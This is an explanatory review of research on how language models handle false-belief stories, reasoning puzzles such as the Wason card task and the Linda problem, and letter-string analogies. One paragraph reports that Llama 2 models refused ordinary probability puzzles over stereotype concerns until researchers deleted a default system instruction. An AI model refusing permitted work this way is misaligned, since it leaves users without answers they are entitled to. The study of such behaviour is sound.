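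One of the six comparisons is relevant to Ullman's dispute. Shapira and colleagues took computer-generated stories about moved objects, some of which leave out or repeat information, and put them into the sentence-completion format of Kosinski's stories. Excluding questions about what one character thinks another believes, GPT-4 scored 52 percent on these stories, compared with 87 percent on Kosinski's. The computer-generated stories require no knowledge of glass or labels, but their wording is stilted ("The boots is in the bathtub"), which may have lowered the models' scores.

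### Supplying one missing step at a time

Kosinski also objected that GPT-3.5 might fail the transparent-bag story because it did not understand transparency, even if it could reason well about beliefs. In *Dissecting the Ullman Variations with a SCALPEL*, Pi, Vadaparty and colleagues (2024) test explanations of this kind. They list the steps a reader has to take to reach the right answer: the container is transparent, so its contents are visible; Anna reads the label, so she is looking at the container; she is looking at it, so she recognises what is in it. With their method, SCALPEL, they write one of these steps into the story and measure how much accuracy rises. A large rise suggests that the model had not been taking that step by itself.

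The stories came from the collection by Shapira and colleagues. In one, a container of ice cream has the label "jam". Anna reads the label and is delighted to have found the container, and the model has to say whether she loves eating ice cream or jam. There were 14 such stories, and each model answered every version of each story 20 times at temperature 1. Pi and colleagues also swapped contents and labels, in case a model associated some foods with some containers. The published version of the study (2025) gives these accuracies for GPT-3.5 (March 2023) and GPT-4 (June 2023):

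| Version of the story | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| The container is transparent, and Anna reads the label | 22% | 20% |
| "See-through" replaces "transparent" | 19% | 20% |
| Anyone can see inside the container | 19% | 20% |
| Anna looks carefully at the container, then reads the label | 33% | 36% |
| Anna reads the label, then looks at the container | 37% | 40% |
| Anna then looks at the container and recognises what is inside | 54% | 90% |
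| Anna then looks at the container and visualises what is inside | not tested | 56% |
| Anna then looks at the container and recognises what it says | not tested | 27% |

Explaining transparency made no difference. Pi and colleagues conclude that a poor understanding of the word does not cause the failure, although they allow that the models might still understand it imperfectly. Having Anna look at the container helped somewhat, and adding that she recognises what is inside helped much more. With both changes, GPT-4 did better in 13 of the 14 stories, and it had already been right every time in the remaining one.

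A longer story puts the label further from the question, and "recognises" refers to Anna's mind. Either of these could have produced the improvement without the missing step. The last two rows of the table test these explanations. "Recognises what it says" puts the same distance between label and question, but GPT-4 scored only 27 percent with it. "Visualises what is inside" also refers to Anna's mind, and GPT-4 scored 56 percent with it. Both scores were higher than for the unmodified story, so distance and mental vocabulary may account for some of the rise to 90 percent. But "visualises" produced only about half of that rise, and "recognises what it says" about a tenth.

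One can still object that the successful version reveals too much. Once Anna has recognised the ice cream, the reader no longer has to work out what she knows.

The 2024 version of the study already includes the caveat that "recognises" may be too strong a hint. The follow-up tests only partly resolve this concern. Compared with the version in which Anna only looks at the container, "visualises" added 16 percentage points and "recognises what is inside" added 50, so the content of the hint mattered more than the fact that it described her mental state.

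The 90 percent result shows that GPT-4 could avoid repeating the label. Given what Anna knew, it could usually work out what she was pleased about, but it did badly at inferring what she knew from what she saw. Whether that counts as a failure of theory of mind depends on whether theory of mind includes this inference. In 2024, Pi and colleagues suggested that the models might lack general common sense rather than the ability to represent mental states. The 2025 version of their paper gave more weight to the opposing view, that someone with a robust theory of mind should be able to tell that a person who looks at a transparent container knows what is in it.

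GPT-4 (June 2023) did sometimes take this step. In Kosinski's control story where Sam looks inside the bag, it usually answered "popcorn", although the text does not say that she recognises the popcorn. Kosinski's story ends with a phone call and Pi and colleagues' with a favourite food, so the two results are not strictly comparable. They suggest that GPT-4 made the inference when a character opened something, but often missed it when the container's material was the only clue.

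### How people read the altered stories

Ullman assumed that anyone with a theory of mind would handle the alterations easily. Strachan, Albergo and colleagues (2024) tested this assumption in *Testing theory of mind in large language models and humans*. Both people and models scored almost perfectly on ordinary false-belief stories. On altered stories of Ullman's kind, the GPT models did poorly, as in the earlier studies, but the 757 human participants also failed half of the alterations. As Hu and colleagues point out, the models did even worse than people, so their failures are real, but researchers can't assume that people would score perfectly and treat every model error as a difference from human performance.

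Some of the stories do not clearly support the expected answers. When Sam can neither read nor see into the bag, she cannot know what it holds. Neither "popcorn" nor "chocolate" is right, yet the model must complete the prompt "She believes that the bag is full of" with something. In the story about the phone call, Ullman kept the original sentence that John does not know what happened in the room while he was away. A reader may take this to mean that the call somehow left John uninformed. The story about Mark includes a similar sentence about both men. Mark put the cat in the box himself, but he has been out since, and readers are told that he does not know what happened while he was away.

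These ambiguities don't explain all the errors. GPT-3.5 also got the glass-chest story wrong when Ullman added that John looks carefully around the room. It also got a version with ordinary containers wrong, in which the cat's tail was sticking out of the box.

A separate objection is that some alterations may not test reasoning about beliefs at all. Ma, Gao and Xu (2023), in *ToMChallenges*, argue that a valid test must make the reader distinguish another person's view from their own. The transparent-bag story also requires knowing what a person can learn by looking at such a bag, and guessing whether Sam would trust the label or her eyes. Shapira and colleagues concede a similar point when discussing limitations, noting that a blind baby would lack the necessary physical knowledge.

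It also follows from the point by Ma and colleagues that success on the transparent bag alone is weak evidence of theory of mind. If Sam can see the popcorn, her belief matches the facts, so a model that ignores Sam entirely will give the right answer. The story is useful when paired with the original, because a model that answers "chocolate" for the opaque bag and "popcorn" for the transparent one has taken into account what Sam can see, or at least some clue correlated with it.

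### Memorised stories or a general process

The false-belief task is among the best-known experiments in psychology. In *How Not to Test GPT-3*, published in Communications of the ACM in February 2023, Marcus and Davis argued that GPT-3's training data almost certainly included many descriptions of it. The two classic papers have more than 11,000 citations, and at least seven English Wikipedia articles describe the experiments. They suspected that GPT-3 was matching Kosinski's stories to this material. They reported that ChatGPT failed when the object was a bookmark that someone had moved in a copy of *The Fellowship of the Ring*, and again when the linguist Evelina Leivada gave it the familiar plot in Spanish.

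Kosinski's stories were new, so the models could not have memorised their text, but they could have learned the plot, in which someone puts an object down and leaves, the object is moved, and the person looks in the old place. Ullman's results fit this explanation well, because GPT-3.5 kept predicting the old place when the plot no longer justified it. Ullman also declined to publish a program for generating more alterations, reasoning that developers could train a model on its output until it passed, and that passing would then not show what the model had learned.

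In SCALPEL, GPT-4 changed its answer when Anna recognised the ice cream, which counts against the simplest form of this explanation. A model that matched the story to a familiar plot and filled in the usual ending should have kept answering "jam", since the rest of the story was the same.

Trott, Taylor and colleagues (2026), in *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning*, tested 41 open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. The models come from five families, including Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5, but don't include the strongest commercial systems. The test used 12 stories that researchers had written from scratch for an earlier study, each in 16 versions. The versions differ mainly in whether a character is present when someone else moves an object. They also vary the order in which the two places are mentioned, and every story mentions each place twice.

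For each version, Trott and colleagues computed

log odds = log p(old place) − log p(new place),

where p is the probability that the model gives to each place as the next word. A positive value means that the model favours the old place, which is correct if the character was absent. A model that had learned only the ending of the classic plot would get a positive value in both cases.

In 14 of the 41 models, the log odds of the old place were reliably lower when the character had been present for the move. A model can show this difference without answering correctly in both cases. If its log odds fall from 3 to 1, for example, the old place is still the more likely answer each time. The best models answered 74.5 percent of the questions correctly, and the average was 56.4 percent. Always naming the old place would score 50 percent. The 613 people in the earlier study scored 82.7 percent.

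Some of these models' answers depend on what the character witnessed, so a memorised ending doesn't fully explain them. The other 27 models show no reliable sign of this dependence. Size accounts for part of the difference, as a tenfold increase in parameters was associated with about eight percentage points more accuracy. In a supplementary test of seven larger models, all of them answered differently depending on whether the character was present, but their accuracy still ranged from only 57.8 to 73.4 percent.

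Trott and colleagues also compared two ways of ending the story. Both people and models named the old place more often after "John thinks the book is in the" than after "John looks for the book in the", although the correct answer is the same. This may be because writing that someone "thinks" something can hint that it is false. This change in wording affected people about as much as it affected the 41 models on average.

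Sahin and colleagues found that a model uses the same *attention heads*, small parts of the network that carry information from one place in the text to another, for both out-of-date photographs and beliefs. To find out which heads matter, the researchers wrote pairs of prompts. In one, Alice is out of sight when a food truck moves to another street, and in the other, she sees it move. For each of the 1,920 heads in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct (2024), they recorded the head's output on one prompt, inserted it while the model was processing the other, and measured how far the answer shifted.

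Two largely separate groups of attention heads stood out. Heads in the middle layers respond to whether Alice's belief still matches the facts, regardless of the answer. Heads in later layers retrieve the answer, either the old street or the new one.

The middle group served the same function in a task with no story. In the programming language Python, `b = a.copy()` makes a separate copy of a list, which keeps its old values when the original changes. With `b = a`, both names refer to one list, so b changes too. The copy resembles an outdated belief or photograph. Across the heads, effects in the Python task correlated closely with effects in the belief stories (0.90, where 1 would be a perfect match).

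Sahin and colleagues then tested whether the signal itself can be swapped between different kinds of material. They calculated how the outputs of 22 of these heads differ between out-of-date and up-to-date cases, and added that difference while the model read a story about beliefs. This shifted the gap between the two answers' scores by 20.9 when the difference came from other belief stories, 23.2 when it came from photographs, and 15.6 when it came from Python code. At temperature 1, even the smallest of these shifts multiplies the odds of one answer over the other by about six million.

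This is hard to explain by memorised stories, since remembering Sally-and-Anne plots should not help a model track variables in a program. The models could still be using a more abstract template in which something makes a record, the world changes, and the question is about the record. Sahin and colleagues acknowledge this, and their evidence comes from only two models and three simple story outlines. They also cite tests by Sclar and colleagues (2025) in which GPT-4o (2024) got 9 percent on more varied stories and Llama-3.1-70B (2024) got none right. Sclar and colleagues selected those stories adversarially, so the scores show that hard cases exist but not how common they are. None of the models in this dispute wrote out a long chain of thought before answering, unlike the reasoning models that researchers have since tested on newly written alterations.

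A general process for detecting mismatches might help to explain Ullman's results. The label "chocolate" on a transparent bag of popcorn doesn't match the contents, but this doesn't affect what Sam believes is in the bag, because she can see the popcorn. A model that detected the mismatch and took it to mean that Sam had a false belief would answer "chocolate". Sahin and colleagues did not test stories with misleading labels, so this explanation is only a guess.

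## Logic and probability puzzles in familiar and unfamiliar wording

A small change of fact in a false-belief story can change the correct answer. The answers to the Wason card task and the Linda problem follow from a rule of logic or probability, so they stay the same even if a researcher replaces every person, object and place. If a model's score then changes by more than chance, the content or the wording caused the change. Psychologists found that such changes greatly affect people's scores long before anyone tested a language model.

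### How wording changes people's answers

In a common version of the card task, four cards show E, K, 4 and 7, and the rule is that a card with a vowel on one side has an even number on the other. The cards to turn over to test the rule are the E and the 7. People often pick the E and the 4 instead, although the rule allows a consonant to share a card with an even number. *Evaluation of Deontic Conditional Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Abe, Ozeki and colleagues, 2026) reports that fewer than 10 percent of people choose correctly.

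Richard Griggs and James Cox, in *The Elusive Thematic-Materials Effect in Wason's Selection Task* (1982), gave students in Florida the same logical problem as a drinking law that a person drinking beer must be over 19. The cards showed a beer, a Coke, the age 22 and the age 16. Of 40 students, 29 correctly chose the beer and the 16-year-old, while none of the 40 solved an abstract version. Psychologists still disagree about why. Possible reasons are that the situation is familiar and that it involves a social rule someone might break. The task is also slightly different, since students have to judge whether the abstract rule is true, but take the drinking rule for granted and look for people who may be violating it.

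Wording matters as much in the Linda problem. Some of the 85 percent of people who make the error may read "Linda is a bank teller" as "Linda is a bank teller but not a feminist", because the other statement mentions feminism. Tversky and Kahneman tried to rule this out by writing "a bank teller whether or not she is active in the feminist movement", and 57 percent of respondents still made the error. In *The Dependence of the Conjunction Fallacy on Subtle Linguistic Factors* (1988), Klaus Fiedler asked how many of 100 people like Linda fit each statement, and the error rate was 22 percent, compared with 91 percent when he asked about probability. Counting people makes it easier to notice that every feminist bank teller is also a bank teller.

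People still find both puzzles hard in their standard forms. *Like humans, LLMs are irrational but in different ways*, from Lab News, cites recent studies in which 14 percent of participants solved the Linda problem and 16 percent solved the card task.

### Seven models on the published puzzles

Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi (2024), in *(Ir)rationality and cognitive biases in large language models*, gave twelve such tasks to seven models from 2023 and asked each question ten times. They kept the published wording and the default temperature. The tasks included the card task with E, K, 4 and 7, the Linda problem, and a postal version of the card task that people find easier. In the postal version, a letter to the USA needs at least a 90-cent stamp. Four letters each show one thing: a 90-cent stamp, the address Italy, a 50-cent stamp, or the address USA. The correct choice is the last two. The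 table gives the number of correct answers out of ten.

| Model | Card task | Postal version | Linda |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 9 | 6 | 6 |
| Claude 2 | 6 | 4 | 2 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Bard | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| Llama 2 7B | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Llama 2 13B | 2 | 0 | 3 |
| Llama 2 70B | 1 | 4 | 0 |

GPT-4 did far better on the card task than people usually do, but the question included a hint. It asked which cards to turn over, with a note in brackets that this meant the cards that could violate the rule. The hint makes the abstract puzzle more like the drinking version, where the test-taker looks for rule-breakers from the start.

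The postal setting helps people, but Llama 2 70B was the only model that did better with it. Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi suggest that the classic puzzles were probably in the training data, which would make them easier for the models than less famous versions. That may be right, but ten runs are too few to establish it. If GPT-4's true success rate were the same on both versions, a gap as large as nine against six would still occur about 30 percent of the time.

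Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi also recorded whether each answer was *human-like*, meaning either a correct answer with sound reasoning or the specific mistake people tend to make. For all seven models, most wrong answers across the twelve tasks were not the usual human mistakes. GPT-3.5 made human-like errors most often, in 21.7 percent of its answers, but another 44 percent were wrong in other ways.

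The card task partly goes against this pattern. GPT-3.5 and Bard never solved the abstract version, so their human-like answers, in six of GPT-3.5's ten runs and all ten of Bard's, must have been the mistake people usually make. Lab News reports that on the same task Llama 2 70B took the letter K for a vowel, which few people would do. A model that turns over the K for this reason has applied the rule correctly to a card it misclassified. Its error has little to do with conditional logic, whereas choosing the 4 suggests a misunderstanding of what the rule forbids.

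Other failures had even less to do with logic. In one reply to the postal version, Bard correctly explained that both the 50-cent letter and the letter to the USA needed checking, but then gave only the second as its answer. Llama 2 70B gave no answer in 41.7 percent of its runs. Its reply to the Linda problem objected to harmful gender stereotypes, so its score of zero is almost no evidence of how well it understands probability. The two smaller Llama models also refused most questions at first. Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi got answers from them without changing the puzzles, by deleting a default system instruction to avoid harmful or biased content.

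### New items for an old test

Bard named the Linda problem in all ten of its replies and solved it every time. Naming the problem is good evidence of contamination, since a model can hardly name a puzzle it never encountered in training. But a model can also know a puzzle without naming it. GPT-4 never named the Linda problem, though its training data very likely included it.

A more reliable check is to write new questions with the same structure. A model that has only memorized the answer "5 cents" to the bat-and-ball problem will fail when the objects and prices change. If the model still succeeds, it has learned something more general than one published answer, though this could be anything from an understanding of the problem to a procedure for questions of that type.

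In *Human-like intuitive behavior and reasoning biases emerged in large language models*, Hagendorff, Fabi and Kosinski (2023) prepared 150 new items based on the cognitive reflection test, 50 modelled on each of its three questions. In one, a potato and a camera cost $1.40 together, and the potato costs $1 more than the camera. The camera costs 20 cents, but the tempting answer is 40. In another, a colony of bats doubles every day and fills a cave in 60 days. The cave is half full after 59 days, although many people say 30.

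Hagendorff and colleagues tested ten OpenAI models, from GPT-1 (2018) to ChatGPT-4 (2023), and 455 people. The people got 38 percent of the new items right. Hagendorff and colleagues note that 3,428 people in an earlier study got 41 percent of the original questions right, so the new items seem to be about as hard as the old ones. Without this comparison, a drop in a model's score on the new items could simply mean that they were harder.

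| Test-taker | Correct | Tempting wrong answer | Other wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 38% | 55% | 7% |
| GPT-3-curie (2020) | 15% | 21% | 64% |
| GPT-3-davinci-003 (2022) | 5% | 80% | 15% |
| ChatGPT-3.5 (2022) | 59% | 15% | 26% |
| ChatGPT-4 (2023) | 96% | 0% | 4% |

As the models improved, their typical error changed. The smallest ones mostly gave evasive or senseless replies. GPT-1, for example, answered the question about the bats with "a lot". The larger GPT-3 models handled the questions well enough to give the intuitive wrong answer, and they gave it more often than people did. The ChatGPT models mostly avoided this error, often after writing out their reasoning.

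GPT-3-curie was more accurate than the newer and larger GPT-3-davinci-003, but this does not show that it reasoned better. Nearly all of its correct answers were to one type of question, such as how long four people take to tailor four jackets if seven people tailor seven jackets in seven hours. A model can get the right answer, seven hours, by repeating the most common number in the question. GPT-3-curie tended to do this on every type of question, even when it gave the wrong answer.

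Because the items were new, ChatGPT-4 is very unlikely to have memorised the answers, but it could still have learned a formula for them. All 50 questions of the potato-and-camera type have the same solution, (total − difference) / 2, which a model could learn from the many discussions of the bat-and-ball problem. GPT-3-davinci-003 could pick up such a pattern from examples in a prompt. With 30 solved examples, its accuracy on this type rose from 0 to 78 percent.

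To test the models on problems that no formula can solve, Hagendorff and colleagues added 50 questions, each containing a false assumption. One asks which famous artist designed the Sagrada Família in Madrid, although the church is in Barcelona. If a model answered Antoni Gaudí, the researchers asked it separately where the church was, to check whether it had overlooked the error or didn't know the location. The pattern was similar, with GPT-3-davinci-003 spotting 18 percent of the false assumptions, ChatGPT-3.5 74 percent and ChatGPT-4 88 percent.

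### From Linda to Bob

Jiang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *A Peek into Token Bias*, looked for shortcuts by changing one feature of a prompt at a time. They define *token bias* as a predictable shift in a model's answers when the words change and the logic does not. Each model answered every question in two versions, and the researchers counted the pairs in which only one of the two answers was correct. If n₁₂ is the number of questions that the model got right only in the original version and n₂₁ the number it got right only in the changed version, the test statistic is

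z = (n₂₁ − n₁₂) / √(n₂₁ + n₁₂).

A model that makes errors at random should lose about as many correct answers as it gains, so z should be near zero. The change in accuracy is (n₂₁ − n₁₂) / n, where n is the number of question pairs. The table gives this change in percentage points for four models from 2024. The prompts for the first row contained one worked example, and the rest contained none.

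| Change | Pairs | GPT-4 Turbo | GPT-4o | Claude 3 Opus | Llama 3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worked example about Bob instead of Linda | 500 | −19.4 | +0.8 | −16.8 | −47.0 |
| Ordinary name instead of a celebrity's | 100 | +16.0 | +16.0 | +18.0 | +16.0 |
| Added detail no longer fits the story | 400 | +87.5 | +88.8 | +56.0 | +77.8 |
| "All" and "some" reworded | 200 | −16.5 | −11.0 | −15.5 | +1.5 |

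In the first comparison, the model saw a solved example, either the Linda problem or a changed version about Bob, and then answered a new question of the same kind. GPT-4 Turbo got 110 questions right after the Linda example but wrong after the Bob example, and 13 the other way around. Jiang and colleagues conclude that models depend on the famous name.

However, the Bob example differs from the Linda example in more than the name. Bob is an environmentalist who may work for a renewable energy company, a job that suits him far better than bank telling suits Linda. The correct option also comes first in the Linda example but second in the Bob example. In most of the test questions, as Jiang and colleagues describe them, it comes first. A model that copied the position of the answer from the example would therefore do well after Linda and badly after Bob, even if the names had no effect on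 it. To isolate the effect of the name, a researcher would have to write "Bob" into the original Linda story and change nothing else. GPT-4o showed no reliable difference in the comparison above, although it did worse with Bob when it also had to reason step by step.

The celebrity questions come closer to changing only the name. In one, the model judges whether it is more likely that the first show of Taylor Swift's next tour is a flop, or that the first show is a flop but the tour eventually sells over a million tickets. With "Lauren" in place of Taylor Swift, the second option sounds less plausible, and all four models in the table did better. Jiang and colleagues write that they found the effect throughout, but it was statistically reliable in 19 of the 54 combinations of model and prompting method. With three worked examples, GPT-4o was equally accurate with both kinds of name.

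The added detail had by far the largest effect. In one question, Michelle is very hungry and finds her refrigerator empty. The shorter option is that she buys food at the grocery store, and the longer one adds a reason. Models tend to choose the longer option when the reason fits the story, but few do when it is irrelevant. GPT-4o answered 360 of the 400 questions correctly with an irrelevant detail but incorrectly with a fitting one, so it wrongly chose the longer option at least 90 percent of the time when the detail fit. The questions were new, so the model can't have memorised wrong answers to them. With three worked examples, it answered nearly all the questions correctly in both versions.

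Some of these questions can be read in another way. When asked whether it is more likely that Michelle buys food or that she buys food because there is none at home, a reader may think the question is about which option better explains the story. The worked examples could have helped GPT-4o by clarifying the question as well as by teaching it the conjunction rule.

The change in the last row is the closest to a paraphrase. The argument "All roses are flowers. Some flowers fade quickly. Therefore some roses fade quickly" is invalid, because the flowers that fade quickly may not include any roses. Jiang and colleagues dropped "all" and replaced "some" with "a subset of". In strict mathematical usage, a subset can be empty, which makes the new conclusion trivially true. Three of the four models scored 11 to 17 points lower on the new wording, and Llama 3 70B's score hardly changed.

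Jiang and colleagues conclude from such results that the models are not "genuine reasoners", meaning reasoners unaffected by changes that leave the logic intact. By this standard most people are not genuine reasoners either, since Fiedler's respondents and Griggs and Cox's students also changed their answers in response to such changes. The results are better evidence of how the models reach their answers than of whether they reason at all.

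### Believable and arbitrary content

*Language models, like humans, show content effects on reasoning tasks* (Lampinen, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2024) starts from a pattern in human reasoning. A *content effect* is a gain in accuracy when the subject matter supports the logically correct answer, or a loss when it conflicts with it. People readily accept the argument that all students read, some people who read also write essays, and therefore some students write essays. They are much less likely to accept the argument that all students read, some people who read are professors, and therefore some students are professors. Both arguments are invalid for the same reason, but the first has a believable conclusion.

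Lampinen and colleagues wrote new items so that they would not appear in the models' training data, and gave them to nearly a thousand people and five models: Chinchilla (2022), three versions of Google's PaLM 2 (2023) and GPT-3.5 (2023). The people and all five models judged arguments more accurately when valid arguments had believable conclusions and invalid ones had unbelievable conclusions. Both groups tended to call an argument valid if its conclusion was believable, whether or not it followed from the premises.

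The card task used both realistic rules, such as that passengers travelling outside the US must have shown a passport, and arbitrary ones, such as that cards with a plural word have a positive emotion on the other side. Everyone had to choose exactly two of the four cards, so a guesser would be right one time in six. People and three of the models did reliably better with realistic rules. The other two models showed the same tendency, but the evidence was weaker.

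The people's overall accuracy was not reliably above chance, even after the researchers offered some of them a bonus for a correct answer. Only the slowest 15 percent, who took more than 80 seconds, beat chance on the realistic rules. Most of the models were more accurate than the people, so the models' content effects can't come from a general inability to do the task.

The effect also depended on difficulty. In a much easier task, people and models nearly always correctly completed sentences such as "If puddles are bigger than seas, then", and false premises made no reliable difference to their accuracy. On the harder tasks, Lampinen and colleagues tried deleting the instructions, adding worked examples and scoring the answers differently. Overall accuracy changed, but models generally still did better when the content was believable.

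This seems to conflict with Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi's finding that most models gained nothing from the postal rule. The arbitrary items may explain the difference. Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi used the famous card task, whose solution is widely available online, while Lampinen and colleagues used arbitrary rules that did not appear in any model's training data. Comparing a famous abstract puzzle with a little-known realistic one therefore mixes two opposing effects, because contamination helps with published items and content effects help with believable ones.

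Lampinen and colleagues offer two explanations for the models' content effects. The models may have copied human errors from human-written text. Or they may have learned, as people do, that believable conclusions are usually true, which is a useful assumption for predicting ordinary text. The experiments can't distinguish between these explanations, but some results do not fit simple copying. On the card task, people most often chose the two cards that the rule mentioned. The models made this mistake less often than people did, but were more likely to choose a card to which the rule did not apply.

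### Permission rules in newer models

In March 2026, Abe and colleagues repeated the comparison with newer models and a stricter definition of the realistic rules. Their *deontic* rules state an obligation or a prohibition, such as requiring a nurse to wear gloves if blood is spilled. Their *descriptive* rules connect arbitrary properties, such as an odd number on one side of a card and an uppercase letter on the other. There were 80 problems of each kind, and a model had to select both correct cards and no others. The table gives the models' accuracies when the prompt contained no worked examples or instruction to reason. The first four models listed are reasoning models.

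| Model | Deontic rules | Descriptive rules |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b (2025) | 100% | 70% |
| Qwen3 32B (2025) | 99% | 60% |
| Qwen3 14B (2025) | 98% | 53% |
| gpt-oss-20b (2025) | 68% | 40% |
| Gemma 3 27B (2025) | 78% | 39% |
| Llama 3.3 70B (2024) | 63% | 53% |
| Gemma 3 12B (2025) | 59% | 29% |
| OLMo 2 32B (2025) | 36% | 21% |
| Gemma 3 4B (2025) | 18% | 13% |

All nine models did better on deontic rules, which concern obligations, than on arbitrary descriptive rules with the same logic, by between 5 and 45 percentage points. The advantage remained when the prompt included two worked examples. Qwen3 32B then solved every deontic problem and 75 percent of the descriptive ones. The best models therefore made no errors on deontic rules but still made some on descriptive ones. Even on descriptive rules, most of them scored far above the human figure of less than 10 percent.

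Abe and colleagues attribute the gap to the kind of rule, but the deontic rules also describe sensible practices in familiar settings, while the descriptive ones pair letters and numbers arbitrarily. A model could do better on the nurse's gloves rule because the rule contains the word "must", makes sense, or resembles hospital rules that are common in the training data. To separate these explanations, a researcher would need to test arbitrary obligations (a card with an odd number must have an uppercase letter) and believable descriptions (if it rains, the street gets wet).

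The study is more decisive about why models choose the wrong cards. Wason thought that people look for cards that would confirm the rule, a tendency called *confirmation bias*. Later psychologists proposed *matching bias*, a tendency to choose whatever the rule mentions. For the rule "if odd, then uppercase", both biases predict that people choose the odd number and the uppercase letter. The predictions differ for the rule "if odd, then not uppercase". The uppercase letter could break this rule, so someone with matching bias chooses it and gets the right answer, while someone looking for confirmation chooses the lowercase letter.

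On deontic rules, gpt-oss-20b behaved mostly as matching bias predicts. It chose the card that could break the second half of the rule 55 percent of the time when the rule had no negation, and 95 percent of the time when the second half contained "not". With the negated rule, it chose the confirming card only 5 percent of the time. A negation usually makes a sentence harder to process, but here it made the problem easier because the card named in the rule was also the one that could break it. On a test with only the negated rule, gpt-oss-20b would have looked almost perfect at this step. The larger gpt-oss-120b always chose the rule-breaking card on deontic rules, with or without the negation.

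### Instructions to look for counterexamples

A different puzzle, which Wason published in 1960, tests confirmation bias more naturally. The experimenter says that the numbers 2, 4, 6 fit a hidden rule, and the participant proposes other triples and learns whether each one fits. The rule is that the numbers increase. Many people guess something narrower, such as even numbers going up by two, and test only triples that fit their guess. Of Wason's 29 participants, 6 announced the correct rule on their first try and 21 eventually found it.

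*Failing to Falsify* (Jhaveri, GX-Chen and colleagues, April 2026) tests language models with a rule-guessing game. A model starts with a triple that fits four different rules and has up to 45 turns to find the right one. For example, 79, 43, 31 are all prime, all positive and in descending order. Suppose the hidden rule is "all positive" and the model guesses "all prime". Testing 5, 3, 2 reveals little, because both rules allow that triple. A more useful test is 8, 6, 4, which breaks the guessed rule, so the answer yes shows that the guess is wrong.

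The researchers ran each model 80 times with a plain prompt and 80 times with each of two instructions that psychologists had developed for people. In *Think-in-Opposites*, the model is told to take a property of its last triple and propose a new triple with the opposite property. In *Dual-Goal*, the model is told to find two rules, one for triples called DAX and one for all others, called MED, and these labels replace the answers yes and no. Neither instruction gives any information about the hidden rule.

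The model reasoned at length before each turn in six of the eleven set-ups, but not in the other five. Three Qwen3 models appear in both groups because users can switch their reasoning on and off. The table gives the average share of games in which the model found the rule.

| Set-ups | Plain prompt | Think-in-Opposites | Dual-Goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six with reasoning | 42% | 55% | 57% |
| Five without reasoning | 19% | 25% | 13% |

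Jhaveri and colleagues summarise the benefit as a rise from 42 to 56 percent, but this applies only to the set-ups with reasoning. Gemini 2.5 Pro (2025), the most successful model, had less room to improve and rose from 73 to 78 percent with either instruction. Without reasoning, Dual-Goal did more harm than good on average. With Dual-Goal, Qwen3 32B (2025) fell from 33 to 10 percent when its reasoning was off but rose from 41 to 60 percent when it was on. Dual-Goal requires a model to keep track of two rules and unfamiliar labels, and this extra demand may have hurt the models without reasoning more than the advice helped them.

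Whether the instructions worked by reducing confirmation bias is less clear. Jhaveri and colleagues measured the bias by dividing the number of tests that contradicted the model's current guess by the number that agreed with it. Models tended to find the rule more often in set-ups with a higher ratio, and the instructions usually raised the ratio. But under the plain prompt, Qwen3 32B found more rules with reasoning than without it, even though its ratio was lower (0.14 versus 0.50). Llama 3.3 70B (2024) ran more contradicting tests under Dual-Goal but did not find the rule more often.

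The ratio is also an imperfect measure of bias, as Jhaveri and colleagues acknowledge. For example, if the hidden rule is "all prime" and the model guesses "all positive", the triple 8, 6, 4 fits the guess, but the answer "no" shows that the guess is wrong. Testing triples that fit the guess is a poor strategy mainly when the hidden rule is broader than the guess, as it was in Wason's experiment and is in most of these games.

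## Letter-string analogies with a rearranged alphabet

New items protect a test against memorised answers, but they can also be harder for reasons unrelated to the ability being tested. Researchers have argued since 2023 about whether this happened when two teams replaced the ordinary alphabet in letter-string analogies with shuffled ones.

### GPT-3 and the students

In the early 1980s, Douglas Hofstadter introduced puzzles such as "if a b c d becomes a b c e, what does i j k l become?" as a miniature model of how people make analogies in general.

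Prompt format affected results even in early tests. In *Can GPT-3 Make Analogies?*, Mitchell reports that the original GPT-3 (2020) performed "abysmally" on strings without spaces between the letters. With spaces, it began to get answers right, probably because a single token in an unspaced string can contain several letters. Even with spaces, GPT-3 needed at least one solved example.

A later version, text-davinci-003 (2022), needed none. Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2022), in *Emergent Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, reported that it matched or surpassed people on most of their analogy tests. For the letter strings, they compared it with 57 students at the University of California, Los Angeles, and it beat the students' average on most types of problem. The simplest problems used six kinds of change:

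| Change | Example | New string and expected answer |
|---|---|---|
| Extend the sequence | a b c d → a b c d e | i j k l → i j k l m |
| Successor | a b c d → a b c e | i j k l → i j k m |
| Predecessor | b c d e → a c d e | i j k l → h j k l |
| Remove a repeated letter | a b b c d e → a b c d e | i j k k l m → i j k l m |
| Fix the sequence | a b c w e → a b c d e | i j k x m → i j k l m |
| Sort | a d c b e → a b c d e | k j m l i → i j k l m |

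### The same puzzles in a new order

Hodel and West (2023), in *Response*, objected that GPT-3 could have learned from similar puzzles on the internet. They told it to use a fictional alphabet instead:

xylkwbfztnjrqahvgmuopdicse

Letter-string analogies with a rearranged alphabet are *counterfactual tasks*, the term *Reasoning or Reciting?* (2023) uses for familiar tasks set under unusual conditions, such as arithmetic in base 9.

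In *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Lewis and Mitchell (2024) discuss an item that uses this alphabet: if b f z t becomes b f z n, what does p d i c become? The last letter changes from t to n, which comes right after t in the fictional alphabet, so the rule is to replace the last letter with the next one. The letter after c is s, so the answer is p d i s. A model that mistakenly used the ordinary alphabet would answer p d i d, and one that copied the new letter would answer p d i n.

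Hodel and West also made the steps larger. In their version of the successor problem, the last letter moves two places, so q a h v becomes q a h m, skipping g. With both changes, GPT-3 (text-davinci-003) scored below 10 percent on four of the six types of problem, while 121 students at the University of Washington did about as well as on the original puzzles. GPT-3 held up only at removing repeated letters and sorting, where every letter in the answer is already in the string. GPT-3 also did worse with the larger steps in the ordinary alphabet, so the new alphabet was not the only cause of the drop.

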